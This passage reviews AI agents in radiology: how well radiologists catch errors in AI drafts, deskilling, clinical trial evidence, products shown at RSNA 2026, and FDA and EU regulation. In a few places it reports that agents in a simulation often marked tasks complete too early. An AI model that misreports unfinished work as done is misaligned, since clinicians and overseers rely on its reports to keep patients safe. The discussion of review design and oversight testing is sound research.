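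All these studies included far more AI errors than a hospital would accept, so they measure how vulnerable readers are to those errors, not whether AI helps overall. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers assessed 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, more accurately with AI than without it. Rarer errors do less harm in total, but people who seldom see an error may check less carefully.

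There is less evidence on drafted reports, and it also comes from single outputs. Much of it measures the quality of the draft rather than what happens when someone edits it. The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* cites a large chest X-ray study in which readers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* covers a smaller study of 35 bedside chest X-rays, in which eight readers were more accurate with AI-assisted structured reports.

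*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) is better designed for studying review. Three readers edited drafts written by GPT-4, and the researchers had planted one to three errors in half of them. The researchers could therefore count the errors that remained after editing, but a reliable estimate would need many more readers.

### The cost of checking 100 drafts

Suppose an agent drafts 100 reports, and five contain one serious error each. A radiologist who catches 70% of these errors will find 3.5 on average and sign reports containing the other 1.5. Suppose also that a report takes eight minutes to write from scratch and five with a draft, including ordinary review. The 100 drafts then save 300 minutes.

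A second check of three minutes per draft would use up all the time saved. If it caught 70% of the remaining errors, it would take nearly five hours to find about one more. It would probably catch fewer, because whatever made an error hard to see the first time is usually still there. At a 30% catch rate, finding each extra error would take about 11 hours.

It is much cheaper to check only the riskiest drafts. The last row of this table assumes that software flags 20 drafts, and that they contain 80% of the errors left after the ordinary review:

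| Review | Serious errors left | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 1.5 | 300 |
| Second check of all 100 drafts | 0.45 | 0 |
| Second check of 20 flagged drafts | 0.66 | 240 |

When errors are rare, most reports flagged for review will be false alarms. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025) tested language-model proofreaders on 1,000 radiology reports. Using three passes instead of one cut the number of reports that needed human review from 192 to 88 and caught no fewer errors. But a proofreader given only the report can't detect that it omits an earlier scan.

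In general, checking cancels the saving when editing and checking together take as long as writing the report from scratch. An agent reaches that point quickly if the radiologist has to repeat its searches and measurements. Even one minute per patient spent looking through the list of earlier scans would take up a third of the 300 minutes. A radiologist who also rereads the whole scan saves little more than the dictation. ("Results from clinical use" covers the time that departments actually save.)

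Letting 1.5 serious errors through per 100 reports is an improvement if the same radiologist makes two without AI, but it does harm if the usual number is one. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), reviewers found errors, many of them minor, in the sentences of 11.0% of radiologists' reports and 12.3% of unedited AI reports. The catch rate may also change. If growing trust in the agent lowers it from 70% to 40%, three serious errors get through instead of 1.5.

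### Deskilling and "cognitive surrender"

Review also depends on skills that people may lose, or never acquire, if an agent does the work. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), which discusses the analysis of bone marrow samples, points out that hospitals want the AI because experts are scarce, yet they need experts to supervise it.

Trainees may be most at risk of losing practice. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, when software moves an urgent scan to the top of the list with an alert, a trainee loses the chance to find the abnormality unprompted. An agent could also take away practice at other tasks, such as choosing which earlier scan to use for comparison.

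The experiments support this argument only indirectly. Inexperienced readers follow wrong advice more often. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study of trainees, found that those who changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's output mostly did so because they trusted it over their own first judgement. But these studies measured behaviour at one point in time. Deskilling is a decline over months or years, so measuring it requires retesting the same people without AI.

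AI may help spread expertise. Pesapane mentions a July 2026 study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. That benefits patients, but the result doesn't show how well the general radiologists would do if the AI were wrong or unavailable.

Hayes (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education*, argues that agents add a further risk. Somebody can check an ordinary AI tool's output before the next step, but an agent might choose the protocol, adjust the scanner's settings, fill in the report template and update the queue before anyone reviews its work. Hayes expects the lack of natural pauses to cause more "cognitive surrender", which means adopting a result without examining it. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to rely on the machine over one's own judgement, because the person may never form a judgement.

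Hayes gives the example of a CT scan for clots in the lungs, where the system sets the parameters in advance. The radiographer notices that the patient has poor kidney function and reduces the dose of contrast dye. The radiographer can do this only because there is a pause before the injection. Hayes wants radiography courses to recreate such pauses, with simulations that contain planted faults and assessments in which students must justify overriding the AI.

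The article is an opinion piece with no new data. It relies partly on studies of virtual-reality training, and Hayes accepts that the link between such training and cognitive surrender needs direct testing. Hayes also runs a company, Virtual Medical Coaching, which the article declares as a conflict of interest. Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking results are consistent with people looking less carefully when AI is present. But their readers still had to make a decision on each mammogram, so the results can't show whether people look even less carefully when those decisions are removed.

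### Designing a review that catches more

Approval points are most useful just before irreversible steps, such as injecting contrast dye, releasing a result to a patient or cancelling a scan. Eminovic and colleagues also recommend that a person confirm a task before the agent closes it, because agents often marked tasks complete too early. In the lung-screening example, someone would check that the three-month scan is on the schedule, not just in the report.

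People who receive too many approval requests may start approving them without checking. Feng and colleagues list this "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem for agents that need approvals. In a simulation, Eminovic and colleagues added fixed rules and a second language model that could block an agent's action and return it for revision. This reduced the share of runs with a serious error from 19.4% to 13.2%, but 68% of the blocks were unnecessary. A person handling every block would have dealt with about 109 per 100 tasks, 74 of them unnecessary. In the simulation the agents handled the blocks themselves, and 24% of runs with at least one justified block still ended with a serious error.

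A good approval request should identify the patient and the change, not just ask "Book CT for 12 March?" It should also list the agent's assumptions, any documents that disagree, and anything the agent searched for but didn't find. A note such as "No earlier chest CT found; one archive searched" gives the radiologist a reason to try another archive.

Pesapane's experiment suggests that reading the scan before opening the draft isn't enough to prevent anchoring on someone else's answer, although the remedy is popular and Pesapane calls it the least demanding protection. Radiologists who made their own assessment first still changed a correct reading to match wrong advice in 33.9% of the altered cases, hardly better than the 36.1% when the advice came first. Requiring them to record their first reading and justify any change might work better, but the experiment didn't test that. Reading first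 also uses up much of the time the draft saves, and it won't reveal a missing earlier scan unless ordinary software, rather than the agent, displays the full list of the patient's examinations.

Linking each sentence to a region of the image lets a reader check for false statements faster. The reader can click on "7 mm nodule" and see whether the outline surrounds a nodule or a blood vessel. The links do little to reveal omissions, because a lesion the agent missed has no sentence to link. For facts from the patient's record, a link should lead to conflicting sources as well as the supporting one.

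Escalation when the agent is uncertain works only if its uncertainty predicts its errors well, and the systems in CliniCARE-Bench gave definite answers too readily. When Eminovic and colleagues replaced their small checking model with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents, those agents made no fewer serious errors. They suspect that the remaining errors look well supported. Disagreement between two documents, or between a detector and a segmentation program, is probably a safer trigger for escalation than the agent's stated confidence.

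None of these measures shows whether the reviewers are catching errors. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other, because workload, missing information or a badly placed approval point can weaken it. A department can test its reviewers by planting errors in drafts, including omissions, and counting how many the radiologists find. If they catch 35 of 50, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%. The software must remove every planted error before anyone can sign the report. Planted errors should be rare, because radiologists who expect one in every third draft will check more carefully than usual.

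### The case for less human involvement

Reviewers can also make a good system's results worse. Suppose an agent is right in 95 of 100 cases. A reviewer who corrects three of its five mistakes but wrongly changes seven of its correct answers leaves 91 right. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

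The Harvard AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol want to give radiologists and AI separate roles instead of having both work on the same reading. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar says in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. Breast screening offers a possible model. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a simulation with more than 280,000 mammograms in which the AI served as the second reader, and a second person read only the cases where the AI and the first human reader disagreed. This maintained screening performance and cut the number of second human readings by up to 87%. The first radiologist reads without seeing the AI's answer, so automation bias has little chance to affect that reading.

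The main objection to such designs is that they rely on a narrow task with predictable input, which makes the program's errors easy to measure. At the Royal College's conference, Panagiotis Kouvaros of the company Safe Intelligence explained that mathematicians can prove that an image model's answer stays the same within a set range of brightness or noise. The method fails for an agent that fetches outside data and behaves differently from one run to the next. The commentary *Beyond autonomy* (2026) objects to the goal itself and argues that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors.

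The heatmap results suggest that reviewers who add errors may also need better information, rather than to be removed from the process. Less review is easiest to justify for tasks where mistakes are easy to see and reverse, such as holding a provisional appointment slot. It is harder to justify for fetching earlier scans, because the draft may give no sign that one is missing.

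## Results from clinical use

An agent's performance with real patients partly determines how closely people need to supervise it. There is little evidence about that performance because most tests stop well before clinical use.

### From stored scans to randomised trials

Medical software can go through five kinds of test, each closer to ordinary care than the last:

| Test | What happens | What it can show |
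|---|---|---|
| Stored data | The system processes past cases | Accuracy on those cases |
| Simulation | The system acts on a copy of hospital software or on invented patients | Which actions it would take |
| Silent running | The system processes today's patients, but staff don't see its output | Accuracy on current cases, with real delays and missing records |
| Prospective use | Staff use the output while researchers follow what happens | Time, errors and how staff respond |
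| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or days get the system | Whether the system caused the difference |

Researchers have tested most radiology agents, including RadAgent, MedRAX and the brain MRI agents of Erdur and colleagues, only on stored data. They have tested a few others in simulation, including six that handled radiology paperwork in October 2026. Yi and colleagues describe another, MIRA, an emergency-department agent built on GPT-4o that orders and interprets scans as part of a diagnosis. In a sealed-off health record system, it was right in 88.9% of cases across eight diagnoses.

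The neuroradiology review that found only nine true agents among 230 records, by Salehi, Keishing and colleagues (2026), also looked for clinical evidence. According to Yi and colleagues, it found one randomised trial, called INSPIRE, and no study that assessed safety. Three reviews of agents across medicine had similar results:

- One included 20 studies. Thirteen used synthetic or curated data, and none was a prospective trial at several centres.
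- Another found seven studies, only one of which had put an agent to work with real patients.
- In the third, more than 60% of 32 studies were proofs of concept.

These counts can't be added up because the reviews may include the same studies. A scoping review, *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research*, adds that studies rarely report effects on patient safety. Many studies are also hard to repeat. Only 27.6% of 246 studies of language models in radiology gave the exact model version, according to an audit that Yi and colleagues also cite.

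Except possibly for INSPIRE, radiology agents that choose their own steps have no published results beyond simulation. The results from live care come from simpler systems. This may not change soon, because an agent that works differently from one run to the next is awkward to test in a trial. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest turning the strategy that RadAgent learned into a fixed workflow, which would behave more predictably in a clinical study but would no longer be an agent.

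### Choosing the scan protocol

Ryan Chung and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital connected a protocol-picking algorithm to the health record. The algorithm applies fixed rules, and AuntMinnie reports that it reduced radiologists' CT workload. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the use of automated protocols rose 12.1% for emergency patients, 22% for inpatients and 56.8% for outpatients. These figures measure how much staff used the automation, not whether patients got better scans.

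The best evidence on accuracy comes from a University of Toronto study of abdominal and pelvic CT in 548 patients. GPT-4o matched the reference protocol in 91.3% of cases, compared with 79.4% for the radiologists' original choices (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). AuntMinnie's *GPT-4o bests radiologists for protocoling abdominal and pelvic CT scans* reports that extra training didn't improve on detailed written instructions, with 527 of 548 protocols rated optimal either way. But the scans had already been done, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o's choices would have prevented repeat scans or unnecessary contrast dye. The model also made only one decision per patient and didn't plan any steps.

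*Scan-do Attitude* (2025) describes a system closer to a true agent. It takes a request in ordinary language, finds the relevant parts of a CT protocol, changes the settings and writes a file that the scanner can read. Its developers tested it offline, without patients.

### Reordering the worklist

Worklist ordering has the strongest evidence of any task here, and the main result is disappointing. In the LungIMPACT trial, five NHS trusts ran an image-reading program on chest X-rays requested by family doctors. On randomly chosen days, the program moved suspicious X-rays up the worklist. On other days, the program's results were still available, but the order didn't change. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 X-rays. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, also published the reporting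 times:

| Median time from X-ray | With reordering | Without reordering |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiologist's report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

The differences in time to diagnosis, time to treatment and stage at diagnosis were not statistically significant. Reordering saved 13 hours, only about 1% of a 46-day wait. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," said Nick Woznitza, who led the trial. An NHS standard calls for a CT within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 CT scans in the trial met it.

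The program ran in both groups, so the trial shows only the effect of changing the order, not whether the program helps by finding cancers. In 53 patients with cancer, the program flagged an X-ray on which the radiologist reported no abnormality. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the program and the radiologist had found something. Fainter cancers may explain part of the difference, because they take longer to diagnose anyway.

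Earlier studies mostly measured reporting time. Yi and colleagues cite a review of 38 of them, in which programs that reordered the worklist cut that time by 43.7%, compared with 7.6% for programs that only sent a notification. Reporting also got faster in LungIMPACT. Faster reporting may matter more for conditions where treatment can start within minutes.

In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) tested alerts for pneumothorax, which is air around the lung that can make it collapse. The test took place at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in the Chicago area, and clinicians were not shown the alerts. A model drafted a report on each X-ray, and software searched the drafts for urgent, unexpected cases. Between February and April 2024, the system screened 97,651 X-rays and flagged 78, of which 56 showed a pneumothorax.

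The system caught 24 (73%) of the 33 cases in radiologists' reports that it was meant to find. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 56% to 85%. The system's flags were ready a median of 24 seconds after the scan, whereas radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes.

One patient went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. An alert might have prevented the discharge, but the system ran silently during the test, so nobody saw its alerts. A silent test can identify such cases but can't show how often staff would act on a real alert.

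### Gathering the patient's history

A team at the Mallinckrodt Institute of Radiology in St. Louis built a program that summarises a cancer patient's history for the radiologist. It follows a fixed workflow in which software filters the record and a language model fills in ten items, such as past treatment and sites of spread. The team tested it on the stored records of 50 patients. AuntMinnie's *Zero-shot LLM pipeline could improve imaging workflows* reports that GPT-5-mini did best, with 97.9% accuracy and 95.5% completeness.

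The accuracy figure is more convincing than the completeness figure. The researchers based their reference standard for completeness on GPT-5-mini's output. This gives that model an advantage over the other two, which scored 62% and 66.7%. Anything that all three models missed might not be counted as missing.

The team also projected $19,525 to $70,942 a year in extra revenue per radiologist, assuming the radiologist reads only cancer scans. The projection uses a benchmark of 240 seconds, which came from timing two trainees as they summarised records by hand. But a radiologist who uses the summary still has to check it. An editorial published with the study calls for tests that measure the net time saved after checking, as well as diagnostic accuracy.

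In a small laboratory experiment reported in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, eight physicians answered questions about patients' heart failure. They took an average of 9.45 minutes with a summary and 10.30 minutes without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of them was working as a radiologist, and a study of eight people can't rule out a useful saving, but the average saving was far less than the full four minutes.

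### Drafting the report

Northwestern's study also provides the best evidence on AI-drafted reports in clinical use. From November 2023 to April 2024, a group of Northwestern radiologists could open an AI draft in their usual reporting software and edit it. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays reported this way with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they began using the drafts.

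Average documentation time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, when radiologists used the drafts. Given the margin of error, the true saving could be anywhere from 8 to 51 seconds. Documentation time didn't change significantly in a control group of radiologists who didn't use the drafts. The drafts saved time even though radiologists edited them heavily. The edits came to 31% of the draft's word count in a typical chest report and 63% in a typical report on other body parts.

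Report quality didn't measurably change. Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no significant difference in accuracy or wording. Radiologists later added corrections to 16 of the reports written without drafts and 17 of those written with them. The correction counts include only errors that somebody noticed. If a draft omitted a small nodule and the radiologist also missed it, the report would count as correct until someone found the nodule.

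The study's design also leaves some doubt about the time saved. The study didn't randomize which X-rays got a draft, so radiologists may have used drafts more often on easier cases. The researchers timed only documentation, not the whole working day, and they don't know whether the saving led to more reports, shorter waits or less fatigue. A saving of 29.4 seconds on each of 11,980 reports would total about 98 hours, but the paper gives a net saving of "over 63" hours.

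The Northwestern study tested report drafting by a model that was not an agent. The model wrote each report in a single pass, using the X-ray, one earlier X-ray and a few facts about the request. It did not look for other scans or call other programs. An agent might write a better draft, but letting it choose its own evidence would add risks that this study couldn't measure.

University Hospital Bonn has published a detailed account of its own deployment. Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026), in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, describe a one-week trial in July 2025. DeepSeek-R1, an open model, ran on the hospital's own server, and 22 radiologists, 17 of them trainees, could use ten fixed prompts in their daily work. Afterwards, they reported any critical errors they had seen, meaning errors that could have harmed a patient if left uncorrected:

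| Task | Users who saw a critical error |
|---|---|
| Writing a conclusion from the findings | 3 of 16 |
| Correcting or improving a report | 2 of 18 |
| Assigning diagnosis codes | 1 of 9 |
| Structuring a CT report | 1 of 5 |
| Six other tasks, including translation | None |

The model did better when it reworked existing text than when it had to reach a conclusion. Users found that checking its diagnosis codes took about as much effort as looking the codes up themselves. The trial had no comparison group, the time savings were the users' own estimates, and the error counts depend on busy radiologists noticing the errors.

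The system is now a permanent service for the hospital's more than 10,000 employees. The staff council agreed on the condition that use stays voluntary and that the hospital doesn't collect usage statistics to monitor employees. These terms protect staff, but they may make it harder to find out whether people check the output less carefully over time.

Agents that read whole studies and suggest a diagnosis have appeared mostly in demonstrations. *AI agents interact with radiologists, technologists and referring physicians* describes a demonstration by Prevedello at the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). A general-purpose agent discussed the case of a 35-year-old woman who was losing the outer half of her vision in both eyes. It correctly inferred that something was pressing on the point where the optic nerves cross, brought up CT and MRI images, and identified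 a possible mass in the correct area. It then suggested a pituitary adenoma, a common benign tumour, but the patient had a chordoma, a rare bone tumour.

Prevedello showed two other agents, one of which reached the right diagnosis. "I think the technology is still not there yet, especially for rare conditions," Prevedello said.

Three demonstrations are too few to establish an error rate, and a doctor might also have suspected an adenoma first, because it is much more common in that location. But the agent described the symptoms correctly and nothing in its manner suggested that the diagnosis was wrong, which shows why fluency is a poor guide to accuracy. The models behind such agents have improved since then, though Prevedello expects that they will always need human supervision.

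### Checking the report

Most studies of AI proofreading use reports in which researchers have planted errors. In one study that Yi and colleagues describe, GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors in 200 reports, compared with 89.3% for senior radiologists. It took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest human took 25.1.

Results are weaker on ordinary reports because real errors are rarer. The three-pass proofreader that reduced the number of reports needing human review raised the share of correct alarms only from 6.3% to 15.9%. Yi and colleagues call this proofreader "the agentic pattern in miniature", but it is a fixed workflow because its passes always run in the same order.

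One study tested a program called ATARI on errors in which a report confuses left and right, using 898 reports that an older commercial tool had flagged. ATARI judged 97.4% of them correctly from the text alone and 98.3% when it also used the images, while only 36% of the commercial tool's flags were correct. Because the test included only flagged reports, the study couldn't measure how many errors the commercial tool had missed or whether ATARI would have found them.

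RadCLARE, a language program that checks the text of radiology reports, is a rare example of a system with results from daily use. Its developers trained it on 1.4 million Chinese radiology reports. According to Yi and colleagues, the rate of errors in meaning fell from 4.19% to 0.85% after deployment. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the program's effect from other changes, such as radiologists taking more care because they knew software was checking their work. RadCLARE doesn't plan its own work, so it isn't an agent.

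An editorial covered in AuntMinnie's *LLMs may boost error detection in x-ray reports* says no one has yet proven that proofreading by language models lowers the error rate in daily practice or saves radiologists time. RadCLARE provides some evidence on error rates, but it is an older, more specialised kind of program than the models the editorial discusses.

### Tracking recommended follow-up

Patients often miss the follow-up scans that radiologists recommend. When one tracking programme started, patients had completed only 43% of them (RSNA Daily Bulletin, 2022). Even simple tracking systems seem to help. *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines for the Management and Follow-Up*, a systematic review on lung nodules, found that they made patients 1.29 to 3.46 times as likely to get appropriate follow-up. Two studies also suggested that more patients received a cancer diagnosis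 at an early stage. However, every study in the review reported success, so hospitals with failed programmes may not have published their results.

In the older of two systems that Northwestern has documented, radiologists flag an incidental finding (something unrelated to the reason for the scan), and the software notifies the right people. *Incidental findings protocol nets 99% resolution rate* (Becker's Hospital Review) says that staff resolved over 99% of more than 25,000 flagged cases between 2015 and 2023. The figures don't include findings that a radiologist mentioned in a report but forgot to flag.

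The second system, in use since December 2020, looks for these recommendations in the reports themselves and alerts the doctor and the patient. In its first year, it screened more than 460,000 imaging studies and flagged 23,000 whose reports recommended follow-up for a lung finding (Medical Xpress, 2022).

Parkland Health, a US hospital system, has tested what its researchers call an AI agent for the same job. According to RT Medical, a Llama 3 70B model reads the radiologist's conclusion and extracts the details that staff need to contact the patient. In a test on 10,000 radiologists' notes, it correctly flagged 513 cases, a sensitivity of 99%. The hospital's older system, which relied on radiologists inserting a standard phrase, flagged 83, a sensitivity of 16%. The new system's steps seem to be fixed, so it is probably a workflow rather than an agent. The test did not measure how many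 patients came back for a recommended scan.

A tracking system that finds and carries out every follow-up recommendation will also carry out the unnecessary ones. *GPT-4o for Automated Determination of Follow-up Examinations Based on Radiology Reports* cites a large analysis in which some radiologists were nearly seven times as likely as others to recommend follow-up, even after adjustment for differences between patients.

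### On sale at RSNA 2026

At the RSNA meeting that opened in Chicago in late November 2026, companies used the word "agentic" for very different products. Imaging Technology News' *Qure.ai to Introduce Care Coordination Platform, New AI Reporting Capability* (2026) covers two from Qure.ai, the company whose X-ray program the LungIMPACT trial tested. One is a new version of qTrack, which turns a hospital's care protocols into automatic workflows. The other, a report-drafting tool, is still investigational, and US regulators haven't cleared it. Qure.ai's founder, Prashant Warier, says that "accuracy alone does not translate into better patient outcomes", which is also a fair reading of LungIMPACT.

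*Jacobian Announces Update to Agentic AI Platform* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes a system that Jacobian has demonstrated and that is part of a research collaboration. Its image model, ARIES, writes a draft report. When the radiologist adds a finding, an agent passes it to ARIES, which analyzes the scan again and updates the draft. This could catch omissions, but ARIES might also repeat a radiologist's mistake, as CT-Chat often did when given false hints. The radiologist could then take the updated draft as independent confirmation.

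Siemens Healthineers presented an assistant that answers questions about how a hospital's scanners are performing (*Siemens Healthineers Introduces Teamplay AI Assistant*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). Rad AI expects its reporting software to cover more than 80 million examinations a year (*Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market*, Imaging Technology News, 2026), but this sales forecast is not evidence that the software saves time.

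For each product, a hospital would need to measure something that the announced function doesn't establish:

| Product | Announced function | Effect to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Qure.ai qTrack | Runs the hospital's care protocols | Share of patients who complete follow-up on time |
| Qure.ai report drafting | Drafts chest X-ray reports | Time per report including checks, and errors left after editing |
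| Jacobian Fluency for Imaging | Updates a draft as the radiologist adds findings | Omissions caught, and radiologists' mistakes repeated |
| Siemens teamplay AI Assistant | Answers questions about scanner performance | Scanner downtime and patients' waiting times |
| Rad AI reporting | Helps radiologists write reports | Time saved and later corrections |

Claims about systems already in use need the same caution. Rowland Illing, chief medical officer at Amazon Web Services, told the Royal College of Radiologists' conference that "Agentic AI is already running at national scale", and cited the Finnish booking platform and the Portuguese telephone triage system, according to AuntMinnieEurope. His company has a commercial interest in the spread of such systems. The number of patients triaged in Portugal measures how much the system is used, but not how many patients it sent to the wrong place.

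### Is administrative work the safer place to start?

Many people argue that hospitals should give agents administrative work before any part of the diagnosis. This work doesn't require agents to read images, which is their weakest skill, and it's easy to check whether a booking exists. Prevedello says that agents can already schedule examinations and handle patients' phone calls. Salehi and colleagues also recommend starting with narrow, well-defined tasks, but their examples are quality assurance, second opinions and research assistance.

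In LungIMPACT, most of the delay came after the report. UCLH says the researchers want a suspicious X-ray to trigger the CT booking, clinical review and referral before the patient leaves the department. An agent or a fixed workflow could send those requests, but neither can add CT capacity. The researchers also call for more staff and equipment.

An administrative mistake can harm a patient as much as a diagnostic one. In Kansas, nurses used keyword searches to find patients who had missed recommended scans. The American College of Radiology's *Tracking Actionable Incidental Findings* (2022) credits their programme with helping 70 patients avoid a missed cancer diagnosis over three years. In cases like these, the radiologist has already found the abnormality and recommended a scan, but the patient is in danger if nobody makes sure it happens. A missed appointment can also be harder to discover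 than a missed nodule, because another radiologist may notice the nodule on the next scan, but a patient who drops off the follow-up list may never have one.

Even a very accurate system would miss some patients. If Northwestern had 23,000 lung findings a year and a system overlooked 1% of them, about 230 patients would get no reminder. The system could still be a large improvement, depending on what it replaces. If 43 of 100 patients complete their follow-up and an agent gets half of the other 57 to come back, the total rises to about 71. But in a hospital where nurses already get 90 of 100 patients to return, replacing them with an agent that gets 71 to return would leave 19 more patients without a scan.

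The objection therefore applies most strongly to agents that replace a working system or can cancel appointments, and less to an agent that adds reminders where nobody is tracking follow-up. Even then, the hospital shouldn't rely on the agent's own record of completed tasks, since agents in the paperwork simulation often marked tasks complete too early. Ordinary software can compare every recommendation in a signed report with the scans patients have had, and send the overdue cases to a nurse.

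## Regulation and responsibility for harm

A program that lists overdue scans and a program that finds nodules can run on the same language model, but only the second is likely to need a regulator's approval. In both the US and the European Union, whether medical device law applies to a product depends on its intended use, meaning the purpose its manufacturer gives it in labels, instructions and advertising. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote in an August 2026 discussion paper that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices" (quoted by the consultancy Innolitics in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026).

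Careful wording on a label may not keep a product outside FDA's rules. In *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects FDA to look at what an output leads people to do, regardless of what the label calls it.

### Which parts of an agent are devices

Suppose an agent handles the lung-screening CT from the first section. It retrieves the patient's records, calls an authorised nodule detector, drafts the report and books the next scan. US law excludes several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including software for administration, for patient records and for transferring or displaying data. EU guidance similarly leaves out software that only stores, transmits or searches for data. The four jobs would probably divide like this:

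| Job | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve records and earlier scans | Not a device if it only moves or displays data | Not a device if it is a simple search |
| Detect nodules | Device | Device |
| Draft a report from the scan | Device | Device |
| Book the next scan | Usually administrative, so not a device | Usually not a device |

The row for the report is the most debatable. If a company sells one product that takes in a scan and produces a report, the product's purpose includes image analysis. The developer could argue that the language model receives only text from the detector and never analyses an image, but that argument is weak when the two are sold as one product.

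FDA could also examine the search in the first row. When a product mixes device and non-device functions, the agency can still review how the non-device functions affect the device function. A missed earlier scan can change the Lung-RADS category, so a reviewer would have good reason to ask about the search.

An agent that combines tools can be a new device even if every tool in it is authorised. A detector's clearance might cover marking nodules for a radiologist who is looking at the same images. The agent uses the mark to assign a follow-up category before anyone has looked at it, which is a different use with different risks. In the discussion paper, FDA proposes to evaluate the final product as the user receives it, not just the language model inside it. In research, Baydili and colleagues similarly treat the whole sequence of models, data sources, tools and human interventions as the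 thing to test.

Article 22 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation explicitly allows a company to combine devices that already carry the CE mark (the sign of EU conformity) without a full new assessment, as long as the combination fits each device's original purpose. If it doesn't, or if one of the devices has no CE mark, the law treats the combination as a device in its own right.

### FDA's rules for image analysis and decision support

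Most radiology AI reaches the US market through a 510(k), a submission showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

In April 2026, FDA refused a petition from Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology software for detection, diagnosis and triage from review. The exemption would have let manufacturers with an earlier clearance rely on their own monitoring plans. FDA answered that one clearance doesn't show that a company can develop the next product properly. It had looked at all the clearances under one product code over several years and found that it had put every submission on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance testing.

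The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists readily notice when such software gets worse. Carey cites the agency's example of screening mammography, where a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) lists four conditions that decision-support software must meet to be exempt from device regulation. The software must not analyse a medical image or signal, it must work with medical information, it must support a health professional's decision, and the professional must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendation. FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026, in *Clinical Decision Support Software*.

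Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, told Carey in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that the revised guidance reverses FDA's earlier position on two uses of interest to radiology, but that software analysing images directly is still a device. A program that summarises a radiologist's written findings therefore has a much better chance of avoiding regulation as a device than one that analyses the scan.

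### What FDA has said about agents, and what it has authorised

The central idea of FDA's August 2026 paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is a grid that plots how independently a function acts against how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence has four steps: information that doesn't direct anyone, information that directs an action, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The paper is explicitly not guidance and changes no policy. It contains 26 questions, and comments closed on October 19.

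On this grid, a measurement of 7 mm is information, while "repeat CT in three months" directs an action. Booking the scan is a supervised action if someone approves it and an autonomous action if no one does. One agent can therefore occupy several positions at once. The grid doesn't determine whether a function counts as a medical device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a threshold question that FDA left open. FDA notes that some agentic systems may fall outside device law, and it proposes no separate framework for those that fall within it.

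The paper includes a test element for agents. According to Innolitics, an agent would have to plan within safe limits, recognise errors in its tools and stop for a person before irreversible actions. A separate element covers repeated runs and rephrased requests. Both elements address weaknesses similar to those researchers have found in radiology agents, but FDA hasn't set a pass mark for any of these tests.

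FDA and manufacturers have publicised no authorisation of a radiology agent or of a model that drafts reports from images. Palmer (2026) reported in June, in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, that FDA had authorised none of the drafting tools and that US practices were using them only in research approved by an ethics board. Companies can't sell these tools until FDA authorises them.

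Three drafting products have a "breakthrough" designation, which gives a company more contact with FDA and priority review but no right to sell:

| Product | Designation announced | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Cognita Chest X-Ray | March 2026 | Drafts chest X-ray reports |
| Aidoc First Read | June 2026 | Detects and describes four life-threatening findings |
| Harrison.ai's drafting software | November 2026 | Drafts reports from current and earlier images and the patient's history |

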